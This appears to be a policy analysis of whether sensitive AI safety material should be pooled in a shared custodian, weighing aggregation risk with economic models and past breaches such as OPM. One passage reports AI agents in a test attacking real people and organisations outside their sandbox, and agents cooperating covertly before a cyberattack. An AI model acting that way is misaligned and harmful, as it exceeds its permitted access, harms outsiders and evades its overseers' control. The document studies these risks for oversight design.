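# Pooling Sensitive AI Safety Material in Shared Institutions: Security Risks and Custody Choices

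## The safety material at issue and who might hold it

A regulator or a group of AI developers may propose a shared store, a single repository for sensitive safety material from several organisations. The usual alternative is separate custody, in which each organisation holds only its own material. The organisations that contribute to a shared store are the depositors, and the body responsible for guarding the material is the custodian, whether or not it owns the material. A custodian with good staff and a single purpose may well guard the material better than most depositors can. But a thief who gets past the custodian takes several companies' secrets at once, and that prospect may attract more capable thieves. This added risk from holding many parties' sensitive material in one place is called aggregation risk, and a shared store makes sense only if its advantages outweigh it.

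### Three kinds of material

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, while the rest keep them on computers they control. Regulators may want to examine a model after an accident, and researchers who study a model's inner workings need its weights because the ordinary user interface does not show them.

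A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers hold the questions, answers and scores from their own tests. Government testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also hold some. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models to the US center, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Overseers want to compare results across models.

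Incident reports record what went wrong, such as a bypassed safeguard, a misused model, or a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. The organisation where the incident happened normally holds the report. Other organisations want it because their own systems may have the same flaw, which also makes the report useful to a thief, at least until someone issues a fix.

### Proposals for joint institutions, and what exists

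*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and detailed plan for pooling. It described four possible institutions, including an AI Safety Project modelled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The project would have its own computing power and engineers, and would get access to advanced models through agreements with the leading developers. Another institution, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them. Its precedents included the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

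The same paper acknowledges that participants in the Safety Project might illegally copy a model's weights, clone the model by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to rebuild it. It proposes restricting membership, compartmentalizing information, and giving researchers only the access each piece of research requires. Researchers could often run evaluations through a developer's interface, while work on a model's internals would need weights, though perhaps not the newest ones. These remedies reduce the amount of material that needs pooling rather than improve the security of a large pool.

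Later proposals kept the comparison with nuclear and scientific bodies. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed combining domestic regulation with an international agency, a non-proliferation treaty and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. In Europe, CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposed a joint laboratory with tiers of membership, so that it could admit more countries later without giving all of them access to sensitive technology. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called in mid-2026 for an international body with power over AI laboratories, citing the IAEA and aviation safety rules as models.

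Governments have built narrower arrangements since 2023. A network of AI institutes established in 2024 has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network as a body that compares testing methods and publishes guidance, which requires far less trust than exchanging the tests. Britain and Canada went a little further in October 2026, when they agreed to share information on the risks and capabilities of advanced models and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

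The United States moved closer to a real store on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). He directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. This access need not include a copy of the weights, because an agency can test a model that stays on the developer's machines. The order doesn't specify whether it will, and requires only "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. Anyone planning an international store first needs to know whether participating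 developers may also share models with foreign governments, which *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns.

The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. Companies and agencies send flaws, many of them found by AI, to this shared store, and engineers validate them, rank them and coordinate the fixes. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that, according to officials, the clearinghouse was already taking in vulnerabilities while its administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had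 not specified how it would protect the data. Not disclosing this can be prudent and does not prove that protections were missing, but it gives prospective depositors no basis for assessing them.

The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reported OpenAI's confirmation on September 15 that the largest AI companies were planning a standards body of their own. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) cites sources who said the founders hoped to launch it without government oversight by early 2027. Such a body could set standards without holding anything sensitive,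 but once it starts checking whether members meet them, it will have to decide where to keep the evidence.

### What "safer" means

Security specialists divide information protection into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) applies the same division to AI systems.

- **Confidentiality** means that only authorised people can read the material. A thief who copies a developer's weights destroys it for good, since nobody can recall the copy.
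- **Integrity** means that the material is complete and unaltered. Suppose an employee edits a stored test result so that a model which gave useful advice on a pathogen appears to have refused. Nothing has leaked, yet a regulator may now approve a dangerous release.
- **Availability** means that authorised people can get the material when they need it. If a flaw is spreading through hospital software and the custodian's servers are down, the report describing the fix is useless.

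A design that serves one of these aims can damage another. Under replicated custody, several custodians each hold a full copy, so the material survives the loss of any one of them, but a thief has more places to try. Under split custody, each custodian holds a piece that is useless alone, and a set number of pieces restores the whole. A thief must then steal from several custodians, but a legitimate user also needs several to respond. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of a Chinese scheme for tracing AI agents to their owners, acknowledges that splitting the keys gives the best resistance to abuse. Among the drawbacks, it lists the risk that too few key-holders may be available when an authorised request arrives.

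Integrity and confidentiality can also conflict. One way to check a developer's declarations about a training run is to repeat part of the computation, which requires someone to keep the training data or the users' prompts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that storing such data creates a risk of leaks, even when it stays with the developer, and may be incompatible with promises to customers that the company retains nothing. A proposal to make material "more secure" should therefore specify which kind of security it improves and how much it weakens the other two.

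### Risk and the likely attackers

A common formula for comparing arrangements is:

**Risk = threat × vulnerability × impact**

Threat is the chance that someone makes a serious attempt in a given period, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and impact is the harm that follows. Multiplying threat by vulnerability gives the chance of a breach, and multiplying that by impact gives the expected loss.

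Pooling affects all three terms, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each of five developers faces a 20% chance of a serious attempt each year, an attempt succeeds one time in ten, and a theft does $500 million of harm. Each developer's expected loss is $10 million a year, or $50 million for the five. If they pooled their material in one store, a thief would take all five sets and do $2.5 billion of harm. If the richer target also doubled the chance of an attempt to 40%, the custodian would have to cut the success rate from 10% to 5% to keep the expected loss at $50 million. Thefts would then be rarer, but each would harm all five developers at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the concern about more attempts when discussing Executive Order 14409, warning that concentrating model details and cyber-threat data in federal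 systems could attract malicious actors.

The formula needs a separate estimate for each type of attacker, because attackers differ in what they want and how they get in. Criminals want material they can sell, ransom or use. Ordinary defences stop many of them, though the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies as evidence that malicious actors and state-associated groups now use AI tools in their operations.

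States have more patience and more skill. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that protecting weights against the most capable governments could take many years of work. It also recommends confining a model's weights to a few physical locations, which gives a thief fewer places to attack. This does not necessarily support pooling, because storing many developers' models in one place increases what a thief could gain from a single break-in.

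Insiders, who already have permission to enter, include the custodian's employees and contractors, as well as visiting researchers of the sort that worried Ho and colleagues. A dishonest engineer at a shared store may be able to reach every company's material, whereas separate custody usually limits them to one company's. Depositors may also distrust the institution itself. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* makes this point about escrow, in which a third party holds material and may release or use it only under agreed conditions. Where people fear the state most, escrow with the state concentrates the power they fear. A developer could reasonably raise the same objection to a store run by a foreign government.

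Since 2026 the list has also included AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. On July 28 the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber test. The institute's *Incident Report* traced them to agents that had attacked real people and organisations over the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. That same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026). The UK agents attacked targets outside the institute, so the incident is not evidence that they raided stored material. It does mean that a custodian that also tests models is running possible attackers on its own network. The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests in response.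 It resumed most of its evaluation work around October 1, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### The case for pooling

Good security staff are scarce, and a shared store can assign them to the most sensitive material. The UK institute had help from the government's National Cyber Security Centre when it rebuilt its defences, help that a small testing firm could not count on. Depositors with weak security benefit most. A large developer that already defends itself against foreign intelligence services may find the new custodian less secure than its own systems, particularly in the custodian's first years.

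Pooling also lets a custodian compare reports from different developers. Five developers may each see one odd failure and dismiss it, while a custodian with all five reports sees a pattern. Officials defended Gold Eagle partly on these grounds. A senior official said in Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) that participants would stop wasting effort by scanning for and fixing the same flaws. Comparison is a strong reason to pool incident reports and test results obtained under similar conditions. It is a much weaker reason to pool weights, since an overseer can compare how two models behave without possessing either.

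Escrow also gives overseers more reliable access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A developer can stop cooperating when an investigation becomes awkward. With escrow, the parties agree on the conditions for release beforehand, and the material is already held outside the company when a dispute begins. A legal right to inspect material on the developer's premises would partly meet the same need, but it would not help if the developer had deleted the records.

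Finally, a store can preserve material when a developer goes bankrupt, changes owners or loses its data, so that investigators could still reopen an old incident and other companies could still learn from it. But the custodian has to last too. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 cybersecurity law that was due to expire in September 2026, and a senior official told reporters at the launch that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged", according to The Record. Before depositing anything, depositors need to know who would take charge of the material if the custodian lost its funding or legal authority, and whether they could get it back.

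## Estimating whether a larger store is attacked and breached more

The earlier example of five developers used a guess that pooling doubles the chance of a serious attempt, and how much better the custodian's defences had to be depended on that guess. Economists' models of how cybercriminals choose targets offer a more principled way to estimate the figure. These models give different answers about whether a larger store is breached more often, because they rest on different assumptions about how attackers and custodians respond to a more valuable store.

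There is good evidence that attackers prefer larger targets. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) reviewed the empirical studies and found none that contradicted this. Arce calls the preference the Sutton effect, after a bank robber who supposedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. Websites built with more popular off-the-shelf publishing software have a higher risk of compromise, and firms with high revenue attract more attacks than smaller firms in the same industry.

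These studies establish the direction of the effect, but a custodian can't use them to estimate how many more attacks to expect if its holdings grow fivefold. Besides holding more value, big companies have more employees to deceive and more machines to defend, whereas a shared store might hold enormous value with a staff of forty.

### Attackers who respond to the size of the prize

De Cornière and Taylor (2021), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, express the attraction as a formula. Suppose a store holds n units of material, a successful hacker gains h from each unit, and the store's defences stop a share σ of attacks. The remaining share, 1−σ, is the store's failure rate. A hacker can expect to gain h(1−σ)n from an attack, and goes ahead if that exceeds the cost, which includes effort and the risk of arrest. Costs differ from hacker to hacker and spread evenly between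 0 and 1, so the share of hackers who attack is also h(1−σ)n. Each attack succeeds with probability 1−σ, which gives:

**Chance of a successful attack = h(1−σ)²n**

Better defences discourage some hackers and stop some of the others, so halving the failure rate halves both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. This cuts breaches by three quarters, while doubling the size of the store doubles them.

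Expected loss grows faster than the number of breaches, because a thief who enters a larger store also takes more. If each stolen unit does L of harm, the expected loss is hL(1−σ)²n². De Cornière and Taylor have this squared term in their own calculation of social costs. They do not apply it to pooling, but the extension takes only a few lines. Divide the store into K equal parts with the same failure rate. Each part has 1/K of the original chance of a breach, and each breach does 1/K of the original harm. Adding up the K parts gives 1/K of the original expected loss, while the chance of at least one breach stays about the same. A pooled store therefore breaks even with K separate ones when:

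**Pooled failure rate = separate failure rate ÷ √K**

For five developers that each have a failure rate of 0.20, the pool's failure rate must be no higher than about 0.089. The table applies this to developers who would each lose $500 million in a theft, with h set so that a fifth of hackers would attack a pool no better defended than its depositors.

| Arrangement | Failure rate | Chance of attack | Chance of breach | Expected loss |
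|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five separate stores | 0.20 | 4% | 0.8% | $4 million ($20 million for all five) |
| Pool with the same defences | 0.20 | 20% | 4% | $100 million |
| Pool that breaks even | 0.089 | 8.9% | 0.8% | $20 million |

At break-even, the pool has about a fifth as many breaches as the five developers combined, but each breach does five times the harm. A government that particularly fears losing everything at once should ask for a failure rate below 0.089.

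The square root comes from the even spread of attack costs, which makes attacks rise in proportion to the expected gain. The pool would break even at 0.117 if attacks rose only with the square root of the gain, and at 0.068 if they rose with its square.

The rule also depends on hackers being able to see how good the defences are. If they can't, they act on what they expect, so better defences block more attacks but don't deter any. If hackers believe that the pool is no better defended than its depositors, the custodian has to cut its failure rate by a factor of K rather than √K, from 0.20 to 0.04. Hackers may eventually learn the truth, and the required failure rate would then rise back towards 0.089. A custodian with strong defences therefore has a reason to let outsiders certify them, even if it keeps the details secret. Gold Eagle's administrators had not specified how they would protect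 its data, so they gave up some of this deterrence.

Some of the damage from a breach doesn't depend on how much the thief took. A small theft may lead to much the same investigation, network rebuild and loss of confidence in the oversight scheme as a large one. De Cornière and Taylor include a fixed cost of this kind, which favours pooling because five separate stores can incur it five times. If every breach in the example cost an extra $500 million regardless of size, the pool would break even at 0.115.

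A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes depositors would move their material into the pool, when many would only copy it. A developer that deposits its weights still needs them to run its business, so the pool becomes a sixth target instead of replacing five. In the example, the developers would still face $20 million of expected loss, and the pool would add another $20 million even at a failure rate of 0.089. Better security at the custodian can reduce the loss added by pooling copied material but can't produce a saving, so the case for the store has to rest on what overseers gain from it.

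De Cornière and Taylor assume that a given level of protection costs the same whatever the size of the store, which makes the required failure rate look easy for a custodian to reach. Under their cost formula, with no fixed damage, a planner who thought 0.20 the right failure rate for each developer would choose about 0.01 for the pool, far below the required rate. But the same formula puts a finite price on perfect protection. Nobody can quote such a price when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, so the formula is least reliable for the attackers who matter most here.

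Their analysis of monopoly also bears on whether the custodian will invest enough in security. A monopolist that sells to well-informed customers invests the efficient amount, because it would otherwise have to lower its price to compensate them for the risk. A monopolist funded by advertising invests too little, because it earns nothing from keeping its customers safe. A custodian with compulsory deposits and a government grant is closer to the advertising case, unless its depositors can withdraw their material or make it pay for a breach.

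### Custodians who spend more as the prize grows

By contrast, in the main model of *Cyber security and ransomware in financial markets* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022), concentrating assets on fewer platforms does not change the chance of a breach. An attacker chooses how much effort, a, to put into breaching a platform with security s, and succeeds with probability a/(a+s), so the chance is even when a equals s.

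The printed paper misstates the attacker's objective as r multiplied by the sum of (δQ − a), where Q is the value on a platform, δ is the chance of success, a is the cost of effort and r is the share of the value that the attacker can steal. In that form r scales both the prize and the cost of effort, so it would not affect how much effort the attacker chooses. The paper's solution does depend on r, and it fits the sum of (rδQ − a), where r scales only the prize. *Efficient Cyber Risk* (Brolley, Cimon and Riordan, 2020), an earlier version by three of the same authors, gives this correct form. The slip doesn't affect the later results.

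Call the prize P, equal to rQ. An attacker who maximises P × a/(a+s) − a will choose a = √(sP) − s, which gives:

**Chance of a breach = 1 − √(s/P)**

If security is at least as large as the prize, an attack is unprofitable and the chance of a breach is zero. Below that level, the chance depends only on the ratio of security to prize. In the model, platforms earn a fee on each transaction completed safely, so a platform with four times the business has four times as much to protect. It buys four times the security, so the ratio and the chance of a breach stay the same.

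A custodian on a fixed public budget can't respond like this. If the prize is worth 4 and the custodian spends 1 on security, the attacker spends 1 and succeeds with probability 0.50. If the prize rises to 16 and security spending stays at 1, the attacker spends 3 and succeeds with probability 0.75. Raising security spending to 4 brings the probability back to 0.50, although the attacker then spends 4 as well.

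Four separate stores, each with a prize of 4 and security of 1, would also spend 4 on security in total. Pooling is therefore neutral in this model only if the depositors' security money moves to the custodian. Developers that keep their originals will also keep their security teams, so the custodian will need new money. If a legislature sets the budget when the store opens and doesn't raise it as deposits accumulate, it would reproduce the rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

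Neutrality also requires clients who can judge the security they are paying for. In Ahnert and colleagues' model, platforms invest less in security when clients see only the fee. The chance of a breach again rises from 0.50 to 0.75 when r and the unit cost of security are both set to 1. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum standard. Depositors in a shared store would need either a right to inspect its defences or an inspector they trust.

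In the main model, each extra unit of security costs the same as the last. Ahnert and colleagues also try a version in which each extra unit a platform buys costs more than the last, and in that version concentration does harm. If the numbers are set so that thieves have a 50% chance of breaching a single pooled store, the same formula gives them a 14.5% chance of breaching each of five separate stores. This version would fit a custodian that had already hired the best available specialists and had to pay more for weaker ones.

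The earlier paper, by Brolley and colleagues, found the opposite. It used a different formula for the chance of success and a different market for security, and found that in large markets a single platform suffers fewer breaches than fragmented ones. It still concluded that clients prefer fragmentation, because a single platform charges more and clients who spread their business lose only part of it in a breach. Because closely related models produce opposite results, a depositor should ask the custodian how much it would cost to double its current protection, and who would pay.

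### Strong defenders under repeated attack

A custodian that is much harder to breach than its depositors may still fail because it faces many more attacks. Geer, Jardine and Leverett make this point in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (2020), as part of a wider case against concentration on the internet. They argue that concentration shifts attacks from small organisations to large ones, can make the whole system more vulnerable, and makes each successful attack more damaging.

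Geer and colleagues base their argument about vulnerability on the fact that a defender that stops each attack with probability p survives m independent attacks with probability p^m. Its chance of survival falls below 1% at 44 attacks if it stops 90% of them, at 459 if it stops 99%, and at 4,603 if it stops 99.9%. Geer and colleagues give the last figure as 4,608, but 4,603 is exact.

They then consider a small organisation that stops 75% of attacks and could hand its security to a large one that stops 99.9%. If attackers would have tried the small organisation once, it gains from the move as long as the large one faces no more than 287 attacks. If they would have tried it twice, the limit is 575. If they would never have noticed it, even one attack on the large organisation leaves the small one worse off for having moved.

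These limits look high for a shared store because the custodian is so much better than the depositors at stopping attacks. Five developers that each expect one attack could tolerate a custodian that draws 287, more than 57 times their combined total. If the depositors stop 90% of attacks and the custodian stops 99%, the limit falls to 10, twice the combined total. The largest AI companies are probably closer to this second case than a small testing firm is.

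The number of attacks also varies. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, hackers attack a target less when they can see that its defences leave little chance of reward. A store that stops 99.9% of attacks would draw one fiftieth as many as a developer that stops 75%, even if the store held five times as much to steal. The limit of 287 therefore matters mainly when attackers can't see the defences or don't care about their chance of success.

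The assumption that attacks are independent needs care. Geer and colleagues cite a figure of 36 million suspicious emails a day received by the US Department of Defense. If each were an independent attack with even a one-in-a-million chance of success, the department would almost certainly be breached within a day. Most of these emails repeat the same tricks, which a filter either stops or doesn't, so a thousand of them may amount to a single trial. A custodian should count serious campaigns that use different methods. It should also allow for attackers learning from their failures, which makes later attempts more dangerous.

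Geer and colleagues point out that repetition helps the defender instead when an intruder has to pass several barriers in turn. Three barriers that each stop 90% of intruders together stop 99.9% if they fail independently. But if all three run the same flawed software, an intruder who finds the flaw can get past them all. This is a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several defences at once.

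The evidence on whether size improves security is mixed. An antivirus company with more users sees new malware sooner and can protect everyone faster, and a custodian that watches for attacks on several developers might gain in the same way. But large organisations are slow to repair their systems. In data on 300 enterprises that Geer and colleagues cite, large firms took 157 days longer than small ones to fix three quarters of the flaws that attackers weren't yet exploiting. A shared store need not be a large organisation, and these delays are a good reason to keep its staff and software to a minimum.

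### How much the combined material is worth

So far we have assumed that a pool of five holdings is worth five times as much as one. The true multiple may be higher or lower, and it may be different for the thief than for the victims.

Material is more valuable in combination when one piece helps someone interpret or exploit another. A thief with one developer's test results learns what one model can do, but with results from five developers, the thief can pick the most useful model for each stage of an attack. Similarly, an incident report about a flaw that lets an intruder into a network becomes more dangerous alongside a report of another flaw that lets the intruder take control. US classification rules have long addressed this general problem by letting officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone.

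Geer and colleagues likewise suggest that the value of breaching a system grows more than proportionally with its number of users. They also cite a median cost of $77,200 for incidents confined to one organisation and $999,500 for incidents that spread to others. The median cost was therefore about 13 times as high for incidents that spread, while these reached roughly eight further organisations for each one where they began. The comparison is suggestive at best, because incidents that spread may have been more serious from the start.

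To some thieves, five similar models are worth much less than five times the value of one. A criminal who wants help writing malicious software needs only the best model. A rival developer might value all five, since comparing them could show which design choices work. The developers' total losses may grow in proportion to the number of models stolen even when the thief's gains do not, because each company loses its own trade secrets.

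De Cornière and Taylor's formula can cover these cases. If the pool is worth A times as much to a thief as one developer's material, and its theft does B times as much harm, the pool breaks even when its failure rate equals the rate for separate storage multiplied by √(K/(A×B)). The table gives the results for five developers with a failure rate of 0.20, assuming they move their material to the pool and keep no originals.

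| Thief's gain from the pool, relative to one developer's material (A) | Harm from the theft, on the same scale (B) | Failure rate at which the pool breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (combination doubles the value) | 10 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.089 |
| 1 (five similar models) | 5 (each developer loses its secrets) | 0.20 |
| 1 (five similar models) | 1 (misuse is the only harm) | 0.45 |

In the last row, the pool can be more than twice as likely to be breached as each depositor and still break even. This is because five places that hold nearly the same material give a thief five chances to steal it, and pooling removes four of them. This advantage is hard to get for weights, because developers keep their own copies.

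The value of stored material also changes over time. A report of a flaw, for example, is far less useful to a thief once the flaw is fixed. Because expected loss grows with the square of what the store holds, deleting half of a store of equally sensitive material cuts the expected loss by three quarters. Deleting old material may be cheaper than improving defences enough to achieve the same reduction.

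### State attackers

The hackers in de Cornière and Taylor's model compare gain with cost, and many decide not to attack. An intelligence service that badly wants frontier models may attack every developer regardless. In that case, pooling can't attract more attacks. Five separate stores and one pool then have the same expected loss if their failure rates are equal, and the pool's loss is lower if the custodian improves on that rate at all. The failure rate the custodian needs to match separate storage therefore rises from 0.089 to 0.20.

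This holds only if the service has enough skilled people to attack everyone. A service with only one capable team has to choose a target, and *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) assumes that an attacker picks the one with the highest value multiplied by the chance of success. A developer's material with a value of 1 and a failure rate of 0.20 scores 0.20. A pool with a value of 5 and a failure rate of 0.089 scores 0.45, so the team attacks the pool, and the expected loss is more than twice what it would have been under separate custody. The custodian would need a failure rate of 0.04 to remove the disadvantage. Dispersal therefore protects best against a state with limited capacity, because the state leaves some of the material unattacked.

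Better detection may change how a state attacks without persuading it to stop. Bono examines defenders who link warning signs from different parts of their systems to make elaborate intrusions easier to notice. An ordinary attacker may give up, but a state with a great deal to gain switches to a simpler method that leaves fewer traces, perhaps a single compromised employee account. The defender still benefits because simpler attacks are less potent, but a custodian should not assume the state will lose interest.

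In the contest model, full deterrence requires security equal to the prize's value to the attacker. A prize of 16 therefore needs security of 16, four times the level that keeps the chance of a breach at 0.50. States may also value the material above its commercial worth. Ahnert and colleagues note that the attacker's reward can include non-financial motives, though they cap it at the value of the asset. If a state valued the asset at twice that cap, and security cost 1 per unit, the chance of a breach under their formulas would be 0.75 instead of 0.50. Clients would also pay for only half as much security, because each unit gives less protection against an attacker who tries harder. Depositors' willingness to pay is therefore a poor guide to how well a store should defend itself against states, particularly when much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public.

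### Cheaper attacks

AI reduces the labour an attack requires. Bono describes a dramatic fall in the cost of AI-assisted attack tools, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure it. Arce, writing before the agent attacks of July 2026, knew of one confirmed large attack by an AI agent with little human input. It was an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in September 2025.

In de Cornière and Taylor's model, cheaper attacks eventually strengthen the case for pooling. If the cost of attacking falls to a tenth of its level in the example, expected loss rises from $20 million to $200 million, both for the five separate stores and for a pool with a failure rate of 0.089, so the √K rule still holds. If the cost falls to a twenty-fifth, every hacker finds it worthwhile to attack every developer, and the separate stores lose $500 million while the pool loses about $224 million.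 Small stores had been protected partly because they weren't worth attacking, and a developer that relies on obscurity should expect to lose that protection as attacks get cheaper.

In the contest model, a custodian with a fixed budget is more likely to be breached as attacks get cheaper. If AI cuts the attacker's unit cost to a quarter, the effect is the same as quadrupling the prize, and a 0.50 chance of a breach rises to 0.75. If the prize also quadruples because more depositors join, the chance reaches 0.875. If AI cuts the cost of defence to a quarter as well, the same budget buys four times the security, which offsets the cheaper attacks but not the larger prize.

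Nobody has settled which cost will fall faster. In Arce's model, both sides have a reason to do more, but the model can't show which effect is larger. Arce also cites Lohn's finding that AI offers greater economies of scale to defenders with several layers of protection than to attackers. A custodian can use that advantage only if it can buy and install new tools quickly, which public bodies with annual budgets often find difficult.

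AI may also narrow the gap between strong and weak defenders. In Bono's model, an attacker's investment in AI makes attacks more potent against every target and erodes the target's AI defences, so targets with the strongest AI defences lose the most protection. Suppose a weak developer with no AI defences has a 20% chance of a breach, which is odds of one to four. A custodian whose AI defences cut those odds tenfold has a 2.4% chance. If the attacker's AI then doubles the potency of attacks and halves the effect of AI defences, the developer's chance rises to 33% and the custodian's to 8.3%. The custodian goes from being about eight times safer than the developer to four times safer. That still exceeds the factor of √5, or about 2.2, that five depositors require, but a custodian that began with a smaller lead could fall below it. Depositors should therefore repeat the comparison as attack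 tools improve.

Bono argues that defenders gain most from linking the warning signs they see, and that companies do too little of this because much of the benefit goes to others. His point about companies is an economic argument, not a result derived from the model. It fits the view of Brolley and colleagues, who warn against shared security systems, where one successful attack exposes everything, but see no such objection to sharing information about attacks. Five developers can exchange malware samples, suspicious addresses and accounts of attempted intrusions while each keeps its weights and test results on its own premises.

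## What past breaches of shared stores show

Governments have run shared stores of sensitive records for decades, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of the breaches almost day by day. The inquiries give details that the economic models leave out, such as how the intruders got in and how long they went unnoticed. They also let us estimate what the same intruders would have taken if each depositor had kept its own files.

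### Clearance files at the Office of Personnel Management

In 2005 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's central personnel agency, was preparing to take over the Defense Department's background investigations of people who need a security clearance. It would then conduct over 90% of all federal background investigations, according to OPM (2005). Its director argued that a single agency could move investigators to the most urgent cases. The two agencies had also been paying for separate computer systems, and OPM expected a shared one to save taxpayers more than $100 million.

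Intruders were inside OPM's network by July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). In March 2014 a third party alerted OPM to a theft. OPM chose to watch the intruder to learn more, and the intruder meanwhile copied documents describing the systems that held the clearance files. On May 7 someone used a contractor's credentials to gain a second foothold. On May 27 OPM expelled the intruder it was watching but missed the other one.

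The intruders began stealing clearance files on July 3, 2014, and continued into August, according to an official chronology in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015). They took personnel records in December and fingerprints the following March. OPM noticed on April 15, 2015, with the help of a network decryption tool it had installed in December. That was 343 days after the May login and 286 days after the theft of clearance files began.

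Intruders at the US Office of Personnel Management took background information on 21.5 million people, personnel files on 4.2 million and fingerprints from 5.6 million, according to *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training document from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence. The background files covered mental health, drug use and money troubles. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* reports that about 1.8 million of the people in those files had never applied for a clearance. Most of them were applicants' spouses or partners. In 2015 the director of national intelligence called China the "leading suspect", and China dismissed the claim as speculation. The US attorney general blamed China outright in 2020, according to JURIST's *US indicts four Chinese military members over Equifax hacking* (2020).

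OPM protected its networks poorly. When the intruders arrived, 99% of users needed only a password to get in, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). The House Oversight Committee's staff report *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had failed to act on repeated recommendations from their inspector general. The case is therefore weak evidence that a well-defended pool would have failed, but much stronger evidence of the harm a breach can do, because pooling put most of the government's clearance files within reach of anyone who broke in.

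Separate custody would have limited the theft, though probably by less than we might expect from the numbers. If the Defense Department had kept its own investigation files, a thief inside OPM would not have obtained its applicants' records. But the attorney general also blamed China for thefts from the health insurer Anthem, the Marriott hotel group and the credit agency Equifax. An attacker who can run that many campaigns might well have attacked the Defense Department too, and the safety of the files would then have depended on that department's defences.

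The intelligence agencies kept their files apart from those of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). They had refused to let OPM take over Scattered Castles, their shared database of people with sensitive clearances, because they feared hackers, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Officials denied that the OPM breach had affected the database, but would not say whether it had ever been linked to OPM's systems. Even so, the CIA withdrew officers from the US embassy in Beijing. Officials explained in HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records* that OPM's files included the State Department's background checks, so China could compare them with the list of embassy staff and suspect that anyone missing from the files worked for the CIA. Keeping the CIA's files elsewhere protected their contents but did not hide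 who its officers were.

Storing the personnel records in a separate building did not protect them either. They were in an Interior Department data centre, which the intruders reached through OPM's network. A single intrusion can compromise several custodians if they share a network or accept each other's passwords, even when their machines are far apart.

After the breach, the government kept the files together but changed their custodian. A Defense Department agency now conducts more than 95% of investigations, while the CIA, the FBI and a few others may run their own, according to *Personnel Vetting* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Nine years after the breach, GAO found that the new custodian had fully completed only 11 of the 16 tasks the department requires to prepare for managing security risks. It had also chosen its safeguards from an outdated edition of the federal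 guidance. These planning gaps don't prove that the files are less safe than they were at OPM.

### Chemical plants' security assessments

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the US government on defending its networks, ran the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). CSAT is a closer parallel to a store of AI safety material because private companies had to deposit descriptions of their own weaknesses in it. Any site with enough of certain dangerous chemicals had to file a survey, which CISA used to identify sites that terrorists might exploit. Those sites then submitted a vulnerability assessment and a security plan. CISA had received more than 108,000 surveys from over 45,000 sites, and classed 3,242 sites as high-risk in June 2023, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics*.

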